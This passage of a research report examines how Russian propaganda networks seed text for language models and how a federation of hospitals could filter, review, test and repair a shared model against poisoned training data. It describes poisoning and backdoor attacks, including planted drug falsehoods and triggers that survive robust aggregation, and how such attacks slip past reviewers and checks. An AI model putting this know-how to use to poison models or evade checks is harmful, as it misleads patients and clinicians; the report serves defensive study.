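The best-documented case is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) investigated it in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, has the full text of their audit.

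The network started in April 2022, and the French government agency Viginum identified it in February 2024. Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites. By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. They copy Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and publish no original reporting. Few people read them, and one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. It concluded that the likely aim was "LLM grooming", the mass production of text so that language models pick up its claims.

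Leaked documents suggest that another Russian contractor has similar plans. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises Bloomberg's analysis of 73 documents about the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia shortly before an election. Bloomberg found three such sites, and their hosting company later blocked them.

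These documents are strong evidence of intent but weak evidence of success, because a contractor seeking a budget has reason to promise a lot. Reviewers should be just as careful with figures from groups that track the network. NewsGuard's co-chief executive has said that the network publishes about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That is close to 3.6 million articles divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified, a calculation that would count every article as promoting one of those claims.

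A later estimate in American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* has a similar problem. It puts the number of "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine in the EU at 504,060 or more a month. The final step multiplies the estimated number of answers about Ukraine by roughly 18%, a share taken from a study by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). That 18% is the share of answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources, and an answer can cite such a source to rebut it. Questions biased in Russia's favour also drew more of these citations. An analyst could use the estimate as a reason to investigate, but not as a count of false answers.

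### Why two audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) reported a rate of 5%. The two teams asked different questions and counted failures differently.

| | NewsGuard audit | Harvard Kennedy School study |
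|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 (15 false claims in three styles) | 13, all yes-or-no |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim as fact, or with only a note of caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Two of NewsGuard's three prompt styles pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. One assumed the claim was true and asked for details, and the other tried to make the chatbot write misinformation. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the app Truth Social, which he had not done. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answer to that question that cited the Pravda network.

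Question wording does not explain every false answer. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four chatbots said yes, although the question did not assume they had. The published audit gives no separate rate for neutral questions, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gap comes from the other two styles. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions.

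Their own study is small, and a few products dominate its results. They asked each chatbot every question in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Judging by the percentages, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and Microsoft's Copilot gave most of the 34 that cited Pravda sites. Only four of those 34 answers used the links to support a falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than successful grooming does, mainly because of which questions led to them. Three questions about widely debunked claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no citations of the network. Five questions from NewsGuard produced 14. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 American weapons laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20. The researchers recommend more reliable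 reporting on neglected subjects.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also create a data void. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of false stories that Zelensky bought the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus with stolen aid. Before the stories appeared, reliable outlets had no reason to mention him and that hotel together, so anyone who searched for both would find mainly the fabrication. The cause of a void matters less to a federation than the remedy, because accurate articles on the subject would help whether or not an attacker created it.

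GDI's study produced a much higher figure than either audit. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large questions based on known data voids and obtained 128 answers on contested or false claims from each. About 70% of the answers repeated the claim, but this includes answers that attributed it to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

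Results also varied between attempts. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. This variation is another reason to repeat test questions. The coordinator should also score neutral and leading versions separately and include some well-covered subjects for comparison.

### More Russian sources in Russian answers

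The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that openly state-run media matter far more than the Pravda network. It covered 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published it in November 2026.

| Language of the answer | Share citing sources that hostile states own or influence |
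|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the others led to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly, but the assistants rarely identified them as state-affiliated. The answers were generally factual, so these percentages don't measure misinformation. Citations did not increase before the vote, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that how the assistants choose sources matters more than a coordinated campaign. During Sweden's 2026 election, the share for answers in Russian was 20.9%.

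Data voids do not explain this pattern well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Data voids may still explain citations of obscure stories, which Alyukov and colleagues studied. Analysts checking an allied model trained on Russian-language news need both kinds of entry on their lists. They also have to write search terms and test questions in Russian, because tests in Latvian or English could miss claims the model learned from Russian text.

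### From the web into training data

There is less evidence on training itself. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined Common Crawl, the public web archive. By November 2025 the archive had captured about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if they had all been in a single monthly crawl of roughly two billion pages, they would have made up 0.002% of it before any filtering. Alber and colleagues increased a model's harmful output by putting vaccine misinformation in 0.001% of its training tokens, but all their false articles were about one subject, while the Pravda sites cover many.

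DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. Its researchers gave the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the opening of a known article and let the model continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. However, DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A page's presence in the archive therefore does not reliably show that a model has memorised it.

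The model could not be usefully tested on Pravda articles because its training data end in December 2023 and most of the articles are newer. Completing an article from its opening is also different from asserting its claim in answer to a question. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, but that experiment tested a backdoor, not false beliefs.

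Viginum took 22 months to identify the network, but Common Crawl had archived little of the English site by then. A federation that acted on Viginum's report in 2024 could have excluded the site before most of the pages reached the archive. The delay would matter more for participants that collect news directly, because they could have trained on the articles throughout those 22 months.

Published lists make such a search practical. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi first searched Common Crawl files for any address containing "pravda", then assembled a list of 306 domains from published investigations. A filter based only on that word would also discard Ukrainska Pravda, an independent Ukrainian newspaper.

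### What exclusion lists remove

GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Known propaganda sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. It was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in either direction.

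One likely reason for the lack of a clear change is that the same claim was available elsewhere. Blocking a Pravda page does not block the ministry statement or news report it copied. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found that 80% of the sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels. A participant that excludes the site but collects posts from those channels will still train on the claims.

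Copies also reach reputable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. A list would also miss the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, since it could not sensibly exclude every newspaper with a comment section.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a list of known propaganda sites misses. They collected search results in nine languages on 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly harm Europe. Trained annotators judged whether each of 2,183 documents supported the narrative. Of the 388 that did, a list merged from four public sources caught 137 and missed 251. About 69% of the missed documents were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments,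 international organisations or fact-checkers, so adding more propaganda sites to the list would not have caught them.

Of the documents the list flagged, 57% did not support the narrative in question. Some of these may have contained other propaganda, so the figure probably overstates how much sound material a participant would lose. The annotators also often disagreed, especially over evaluative questions such as whether Russia's economy is stable.

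Having a language model read each document worked better. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-5.4, found 69% of the supporting documents, and 73% of its flags were correct. A participant with confidential files could run an open model on its own machines. The larger of the two open models tested performed nearly as well, with an F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.4. The smaller models tended to flag articles that discussed a narrative without endorsing it, so filtering with them might remove reporting that contradicts the narrative.

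A Latvian developer ran into these limits when preparing real training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, trained in one place. The developers excluded sites banned by authorities such as Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those associated with geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. Removing whole topics catches propaganda that no list covers, but also removes honest Russian-language reporting on the same subjects and so enlarges the data void.

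Adding a list of known false claims may help more than extending a list of sites. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that combined ratings of 35,000 publishers with the company's catalogue of false claims. When a question or answer matched a catalogued claim, the system gave the model NewsGuard's rebuttal. On 30 questions about Russian falsehoods, ten leading chatbots repeated the falsehood 20% of the time, while the protected system never did.

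NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test used the kind of claims its catalogue is designed to cover. The result therefore does not show how the system would handle a new falsehood. Supplying the rebuttal also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In federated training, participants could use the catalogue to find false passages before training, or add the rebuttals to their training data, but these tests included neither use.

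### Who decides what goes on a list

Site lists need constant updating. NewsGuard counted about 150 Pravda sites in March 2025 and more than 200 by December. Sadeghi and Blachez warn that new ones could appear the day after a developer blocks all the old ones. The false claims change more slowly than the addresses, which is another reason to search for the text itself.

Lists can also cause political disputes. American conservatives have criticised the ratings of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), and the US government used an immigration policy to bar its chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country. A federal court suspended that policy in July 2026, according to GDI. An encyclopaedia article, *Global Disinformation Index*, lists Britain's foreign ministry among the organisation's funders and reports that GDI rated a third of the Italian news sites it assessed in 2022 as high risk.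 Members of an international federation could reasonably disagree about using such ratings to decide what their model learns.

Participants will find it easier to agree on documented facts, such as who owns a site or whether it has repeatedly copied a sanctioned outlet. Analysts can record the reason for each exclusion and let publishers appeal. If a site is merely controversial, participants can keep its articles and check the individual claims.

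### Sharing warnings without helping the attacker

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It covers the poisoning of training data and includes case studies and possible countermeasures. Ten hospitals can use ATLAS to describe an attack in the same terms, but not to find out which false claim about a drug is spreading this month. In October 2024 MITRE also launched a scheme for exchanging anonymised reports of AI incidents.

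Several government bodies track the claims themselves. Viginum publishes investigations, and Latvia's media regulator publishes the addresses of restricted sites. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, publisher of *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), provides expertise and training to 35 participating states, the EU and NATO. These channels mainly serve governments, so a hospital federation may need a health ministry or regulator to pass warnings on.

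Cooperation among AI companies seems less settled. An EU official, Chiara Zannini, has called on them to work together to detect LLM grooming, according to MLex's *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*. The American Sunlight Project says the US government has withdrawn from work against foreign influence. A federation that relies on a single government's reports could lose them after an election.

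Sharing also gives information to attackers. A public exclusion list shows the operators of a propaganda network which domains they need to replace. A dishonest participant that receives the list of suspect claims can plant a claim that is not on it, or reword its documents to avoid the search terms. Replies can also reveal something about what a participant collects, as when an intelligence service tells its allies that it found a certain article 40 times.

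The lists should therefore go to different people. Participants need the excluded sites and search terms to filter their own data, and an attacker can find many of the sites in public reports anyway. The coordinator can keep the test questions to itself or share them only with an outside examiner. It can also ask participants to report only whether a search found anything, and request details if several say it did. If the attacker works for the coordinator, someone else must hold the questions.

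## What can expert reviewers catch, and how much can they review?

Most of the checks described so far eventually require a person to make a decision, such as when a filter can neither confirm nor refute a claim, an update looks odd, or the shared model changes its answer about the kidney drug. Experts do well when they know which claim to look for, but worse when they have to find an unknown falsehood among honest text, and a filter can easily send them more than they can read. The evidence comes from doctors, fact-checkers and other readers who judged clinical notes, articles and AI answers, and none of it was collected in a federation.

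### Four tasks and what each reviewer can see

| Task | What the reviewer decides | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a passage before training | Whether the text is false or misleading | The full passage, if the reviewer works for the participant; otherwise a copy without identifying details |
| Judging a flagged participant | Whether an honest cause explains its unusual updates | The dataset list, the log of changes and counts of patients by diagnosis; the files only on a visit |
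| Assessing model answers | Whether an answer would mislead a user | The question, the answer and reference evidence, but not which version of the model wrote the answer |
| Designing attacks for an exercise | Which falsehoods might get past the checks | A separate copy of the model, with public or invented documents |

Removing identifying details from clinical notes takes a lot of work. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) prepared 488 notes from three hospital systems for research on medical errors. Software removed the identifying details, two people independently checked each note, and a third settled any differences. Researchers must still sign an agreement to use the notes. Having two people check each passage could take longer than the review itself, so a hospital would do better to have its own staff screen passages and send only disputed ones to outside reviewers.

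If a kidney clinic is flagged for unusual updates, a kidney specialist could look at its diagnosis counts and say whether its patients might explain the updates. But a dishonest clinic may have just as many kidney patients, so the counts show only that an innocent explanation is possible.

### How often doctors notice a planted error

Ben Abacha and colleagues also tested two doctors on notes that were either correct or contained one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. About half of the notes in the test collection contained an error. One doctor judged 79.6% of the notes correctly and the other 71.6%. When they also had to identify the wrong sentence, both scored about 66%. The best language model in the 2024 comparison judged 70.2% of the notes correctly, and newer models may do better.

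Some of these errors were easier to find than a well-made attack would be. Each error in the notes from real hospitals had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A false guideline on the kidney drug could be internally consistent, so a reviewer would need to know the correct advice or look it up.

Doctors are most useful for catching errors in reasoning. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that doctors consistently flagged notes with subtle contradictions between cause and effect, which models often missed. One model overlooked a treatment plan that did not fit the patient's earlier circulation measurements. Nan's *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) points out that many misleading health claims are partly true or taken out of context, so doctors' review complements automated claim checking.

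Reviewers might also try to recognise mass-produced falsehoods by their style. Some people are very good at spotting machine-written text. In one experiment from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five practised readers correctly sorted all 60 articles by majority vote, even though software had paraphrased the machine-written ones. Medical specialists did worse. The three liver surgeons in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* recognised 73% of machine-written texts, but all three mistook the one GPT-4 text for human work. Reviewers of urology abstracts in *Confidence without consensus?* were right only about half the time.

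Machine-written text may be true. In a two-month trial reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI assistant to help write 7,545 notes. A hospital that rejected all machine-written text would lose genuine records like these.

### Experts agree more on narrow questions

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked experts with fact-checking experience whether the available evidence supported about 300 claims from chatbots' answers on politics. The experts' agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.83 when experts in the same project sorted sources into types, such as scholarly or journalistic.

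The fact-checkers' recorded reasons showed that they mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably disagree on whether the evidence supported "most". Medical reviewers would face the same difficulty with phrases like "generally safe".

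In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), two experts had the narrower task of deciding whether each of 360 AI responses corrected a false statement in the question. Their agreement was 0.859 on a similar scale, although both belonged to the research team and so knew the criterion well. Agreement on ratings of clinical summaries falls between these extremes. Three raters in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* reached 0.64 on overall quality, measured in a different way, and 0.42 to 0.71 on single criteria.

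A federation should therefore ask reviewers specific questions wherever it can, such as "Does this say that the drug is safe for patients with kidney failure?" rather than "Is this misleading?" This is easiest when reviewers assess model answers, because the testers have already chosen the claim to look for. Software can also answer many of these questions. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), two people who had not seen an AI judge's verdicts assessed whether 300 AI-written reports had adopted a known false conclusion. The AI judge's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with theirs. A federation's reviewers could then check a sample of the software's verdicts and read the doubtful cases.

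In Alber and colleagues' poisoning experiment, described earlier, clinicians considered a broader question. They judged whether answers from poisoned and clean models could cause medical harm, without knowing which model had produced each one. A summary for doctors by Babatunde Carew gives a p-value of 0.038 for the roughly 5% rise in inaccurate answers. If poisoning had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, so the evidence is fairly modest. Finding the harm also required comparing many answers from both kinds of model, because the clinicians could not have inferred an attack from one wrong answer.

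### A year of reading

The earlier example of a hospital that screens a million passages, 100 of them false, shows how much reading a filter can create. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the number of flagged passages is

0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 90 + 49,995 = 50,085

Reviewing about 50,000 items at two minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The reviewer would come across a planted falsehood about once every 18.5 hours of reading.

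The next table shows the effect of a lower false-positive rate if recall stays at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Honest passages flagged | Flagged passages per planted falsehood | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 557 | 1,670 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 112 | 336 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 | 36 |

Making a filter less sensitive usually lowers its recall as well. If recall fell to 60%, the reviewer would have less to read, but 40 falsehoods would go into training unread instead of 10.

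Two minutes may also be too short. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which physicians spent about nine minutes on each diagnostic case. Those cases probably required more thought than a typical passage, but at that pace reviewing the 50,085 passages would take about 7,500 hours.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI, illustrates the risk of rushed review. Its reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each rationale (Ríos, 2025). The research company FutureHouse later found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Scale AI, which helped create the test, put the rate at 18% after its own check. Reviewers of ordinary text would probably miss fewer errors, because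 the test accepted only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, and that rule tends to let in questions with faulty answers.

The hospital can also read the most dangerous passages first instead of changing the filter. Suppose 4,000 of the flagged passages concern facts on its critical list and contain 60 of the 90 planted falsehoods. A reviewer could read them in 133 hours and would find one falsehood in every 67 passages on average. The hospital could then exclude the other 46,085 flagged passages from training without reading them, which would remove 4.6% of its text. That may be acceptable if those passages are a random mixture, but not if the filter flagged them because they describe rare diseases.

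Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer correctly judges 75% of false passages and 75% of honest ones, close to the doctors' overall accuracy in *MEDEC*, the full review catches about 68 of the 90 falsehoods and rejects about 12,500 honest passages. It can't catch the 10 falsehoods that the filter missed. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged passages would take another 100 hours, and the reviewer would have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of those 10.

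### Deference and fatigue

Seeing a machine's verdict can make an expert less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so these figures do not predict how often an ordinary filter would mislead its reviewers.

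Having the filter explain its verdict may not reduce this deference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently do so and can increase trust in wrong advice. Junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with incorrect AI verdicts, and people defer more when a verdict is hard to check. A heart specialist reviewing a claim about kidney disease is a non-specialist, so the hospital should assign passages by subject rather than to whichever doctor is free.

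Reviewers may also fail to act because the software has not alerted them, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error. Reviewers using a training filter could make this error by assuming that every unflagged passage is sound.

A filter that is wrong 556 times out of 557 might instead lead tired reviewers to approve everything. None of these studies measured how accuracy changes over hundreds of hours of reading. Doctors' habits of correcting AI-written notes vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of them and 16% said a tenth or fewer. Some of the difference may come from the quality of the notes.

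### Blind review, rotation, reasons and appeals

To limit deference to the filter, each reviewer can give a verdict before seeing the filter's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that people agreed strongly with an AI judge after reading its reasoning, but cautions that the reasoning probably influenced them. The hospital should also mix in some unflagged passages, because otherwise reviewers will know that the filter flagged everything they are reading.

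In blind double review, two people judge each passage without seeing each other's verdict, and a third decides if they disagree. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final verdict is right about 84% of the time. In the example above, the reviewers would catch about 76 of the 90 falsehoods and reject about 7,800 honest passages instead of 12,500. Review time would increase from 1,670 hours to nearly 4,000. Double review would help less if the reviewers had learned from the same outdated textbook, because they would make the same mistakes.

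Double review also limits the harm a dishonest reviewer can do. If a passage needs two approvals and the coordinator assigns reviewers at random, one dishonest reviewer can't admit a false passage alone, but could still keep rejecting a rival's honest material. Rotation prevents the same person from always judging the same participant, but a new reviewer may not know what is normal for a kidney clinic. None of the studies described here tested rotation.

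Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small federation. When rival drug companies train a model together, a reviewer from one company could learn a rival's plans or exclude data that would help that rival. In a federation of ten hospitals, the only kidney specialists may work at the hospital under suspicion. They can explain their evidence, but an outside specialist should make the decision. Wilde and colleagues require panels with a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds, because people will distrust a panel that seems to represent one side. The researchers did not test whether mixed panels reach better verdicts.

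Their results more directly support recording reasons, since the fact-checkers' notes showed why they disagreed. In another part of the project, agreement on the same examples rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the rules for classifying sources.

Some evidence also suggests that a second review is worthwhile. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. This supports an appeals process only indirectly, because the experts had accepted these claims, whereas an appeal would come from a participant they had rejected. A participant that appeals should receive the reasons and evidence for the decision, and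 people who did not make that decision should hear the appeal.

### Practising attacks before a real one

The supervised exercises that Lee and colleagues propose for military alliances have five steps:

1. An assessment of the system's weaknesses guides an AI-driven process that designs threats.
2. "Red team" language models carry out simulated attacks, and "blue team" models develop defences.
3. Military experts review the tactics and results to keep the exercise realistic.
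4. Both sides adapt and try again until the defences reach an acceptable level.
5. Other models monitor the system in use. Automated procedures handle minor threats, and serious ones go to expert analysts.

Lee and colleagues report no trial of this procedure. They also do not define an acceptable defence or a serious threat, though the definition of a serious threat would largely determine how much work reaches the analysts. They designed the procedure to counter prompt injection, so a federation would have to adapt it to planted training data.

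In a hospital version of the red-team exercise, a kidney specialist would choose a falsehood that a colleague might believe, and the red team's model would write documents that support it. The team would then train a separate copy of the shared model on those documents and record which checks raised an alarm. In *MEDEC*, four medical students created plausible errors by replacing correct medical terms with similar but wrong ones, sometimes chosen from software suggestions.

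The hospital could also mix some of these documents into the reviewers' ordinary work to measure how many they catch. Each false passage should have a correct version that differs by a single sentence, like the paired notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026). A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every false passage, but would also reject all the correct versions. Different reviewers should receive the two versions, since anyone who saw both would spot the changed sentence. The team has to log every planted document and remove it before real training starts, or the exercise could poison the model.

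## How do the checks work together, and what happens when they miss?

Several checks together catch more falsehoods than any one of them if they fail for different reasons. A false claim from a trusted source about a thinly documented subject can still get past them all, so a federation also needs a plan for repairing its model. This section uses an invented example with illustrative rates.

Ten hospitals train a shared language model. Hospital 4 subscribes to a drug-information service that it has trusted for years. Just before round 12, an intruder at the service changes one entry to describe a newly approved drug as safe for patients with kidney failure. Hospital 4 downloads the entry and prepares it for training.

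| Check | What it examines | Result | What could have stopped the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The address, hash and signature, all valid because the service itself published the altered entry | Passes | A comparison with the service's previous version of the entry |
| Threat intelligence | Lists of suspect sites and claims, none of which mention the service or the drug | Passes | A warning from another subscriber |
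| Comparison of sources | The hospital's library, which has nothing on this drug and kidney failure | Refers the claim to a reviewer | A trial report or guideline in the library |
| Expert review | The passage and the name of the service | Passes | A kidney specialist who judged the text without seeing its source |
| Screening of updates | The length and direction of ten updates, none of them unusual | Passes | Probably nothing, because one claim changes so little |
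| Tests of the shared model | Answers about 2,000 critical facts, chosen before the drug existed | Passes | A rule that adds every new drug to the list |

The best chance to stop the claim came when the filter found no evidence for or against it and sent it to a heart specialist for review. The specialist had a long queue and accepted the claim because the service had a good reputation. If the intruder had changed the entry for an older drug, the library would have contained guidelines that contradicted the claim, and the filter would have stopped it before training.

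### How the errors combine

Suppose that comparing sources misses 50% of false claims, testing the model misses 40% and screening updates misses 60%. If the three checks make their mistakes independently, the share of false claims that gets past all of them is

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.12

or 12%. If they fail on the same cases, as many as 40% get through. The figure can't be higher, because the tests alone catch the other 60%.

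The truth will usually lie in between, because some subjects are hard for every check. In the next table, half of the false claims concern well-documented subjects, half concern data voids, and the checks fail independently within each half.

| Subject of the claim | Comparison misses | Tests miss | Screening misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
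| Data void | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Both together | 50% | 40% | 60% | 25.5% |

Each check has the same overall miss rate as before, but more than twice as many claims get through. An attacker who can choose the subject will choose a data void, where the three checks stop only about half of the claims. Hospitals that measure each check separately and multiply the results will therefore overestimate their protection.

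False alarms accumulate too. Treat one hospital's documents and update in one round as a single contribution, and suppose that the three checks wrongly reject 2%, 5% and 3% of honest contributions. If their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one check rejects is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.097

or about 10%. Over 40 rounds, ten honest hospitals would lose about 39 of their 400 contributions. Overlap helps here: if the checks always object to the same contributions, the total is only 5%. But then the losses are likely to fall on the same hospital again and again, such as one with many kidney patients.

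The hospitals could instead reject a contribution only when two checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this cuts wrongful rejections to 0.3% but lets 50% of false claims through. A better rule is to exclude a contribution after two flags and send it to a reviewer after one. About 9% of honest contributions would then need review, and reviewers' time is already scarce. The miss rate would stay at 12% only if the reviewer never made a mistake.

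### Checks that fail together

Checks that rely on the same reference are the most likely to miss the same falsehood. If the hospitals had put the new drug on their list of critical facts, they might have copied the expected answer from the same drug-information service. The test would then have scored the false answer as correct. Whoever writes the test answers should therefore use different references from those used to filter the documents.

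Several checks can also depend on the same trust in a source. The provenance record, the source's reliability grade and the reviewer's verdict all rested on the service's reputation, so the three approvals gave little more assurance than one. A data void weakens several checks at once, because the library has no contrary text, the other hospitals have no records that would correct the model, and the testers don't think to ask the question.

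Similar methods also tend to share weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the ProtegoFed filter, tested five robust rules for combining updates: Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns) and the more recent FoundationFL. They tried 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, with poisoned examples that honest participants had unknowingly collected. In nine combinations, the backdoor still worked at least 89% of the time under all five rules. In another, all five cut its success from 99% to about 20% or less. FoundationFL sometimes did clearly better than the rest, and cut one attack's success to 15% while the other four left it above 90%. In most cases, though, a federation would have gained little by running all five rules instead of one.

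Combining different methods worked better. ProtegoFed was paired with FreqFed, a separate screen against malicious participants, and together they eliminated the backdoor even when 40% of participants were malicious. These experiments used triggers, so they don't show how often both checks would miss a false claim planted without one. Screening offers little reassurance against such claims, since ShadeEdit's simulated attack on chosen topics almost always got past robust aggregation.

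### Stopping the model and going back

After round 40, a pharmacist at Hospital 7 asks the model for a leaflet for dialysis patients, and the leaflet recommends the drug. By then, Hospital 4 has trained on the false entry for 29 rounds, and no other hospital has data on the question. In the simple drug model from the start of the report, where x measures how far the answer has moved from true (0) to false (1), x has reached 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 0.95.

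The hospitals should stop using and distributing the model even if they don't yet know the cause, and warn any clinicians who may have relied on its advice about the drug. They should also keep a copy of the faulty version as evidence. The coordinator then looks for the last sound version. If it has kept all 40 versions, it can measure how probable the false answer is in the middle one, then repeat the test in the earlier or later half. If that probability rose steadily from version to version, this leads to version 11 in at most six tests.

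An automatic rollback would probably not have helped. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has participants measure the shared model's loss on their own data and discards a new version if

e_t > γ · e_(t−1)

where e_t is the average loss in round t and γ sets the tolerated increase. Training then resumes from the last approved version. This suits severe attacks, after which, in the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to regain its accuracy even over several clean rounds. One false sentence about a new drug would barely change the average loss.

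Going back to version 11 discards 290 contributions, 261 of them from hospitals that never had the false entry. The hospitals can still use that version while they repair the model.

### Tracing the contribution

The coordinator now knows when the claim entered, but not from where. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, trace a model's output to participants by using a property of averaging. Each neuron in the shared model is a weighted average of the participants' corresponding neurons. Its output, before the neuron's activation function, therefore splits into one part per participant. TraceFL scores participant k as follows:

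score(k) = Σ_j β_j · c_j · p_k · (w_kj · z_j)

Here z_j is the input to neuron j, w_kj contains participant k's weights for that neuron, and p_k is the participant's share of the average. The factor c_j measures how strongly the neuron affects the output, and β_j gives later layers more influence. The participant with the highest score is the most likely source.

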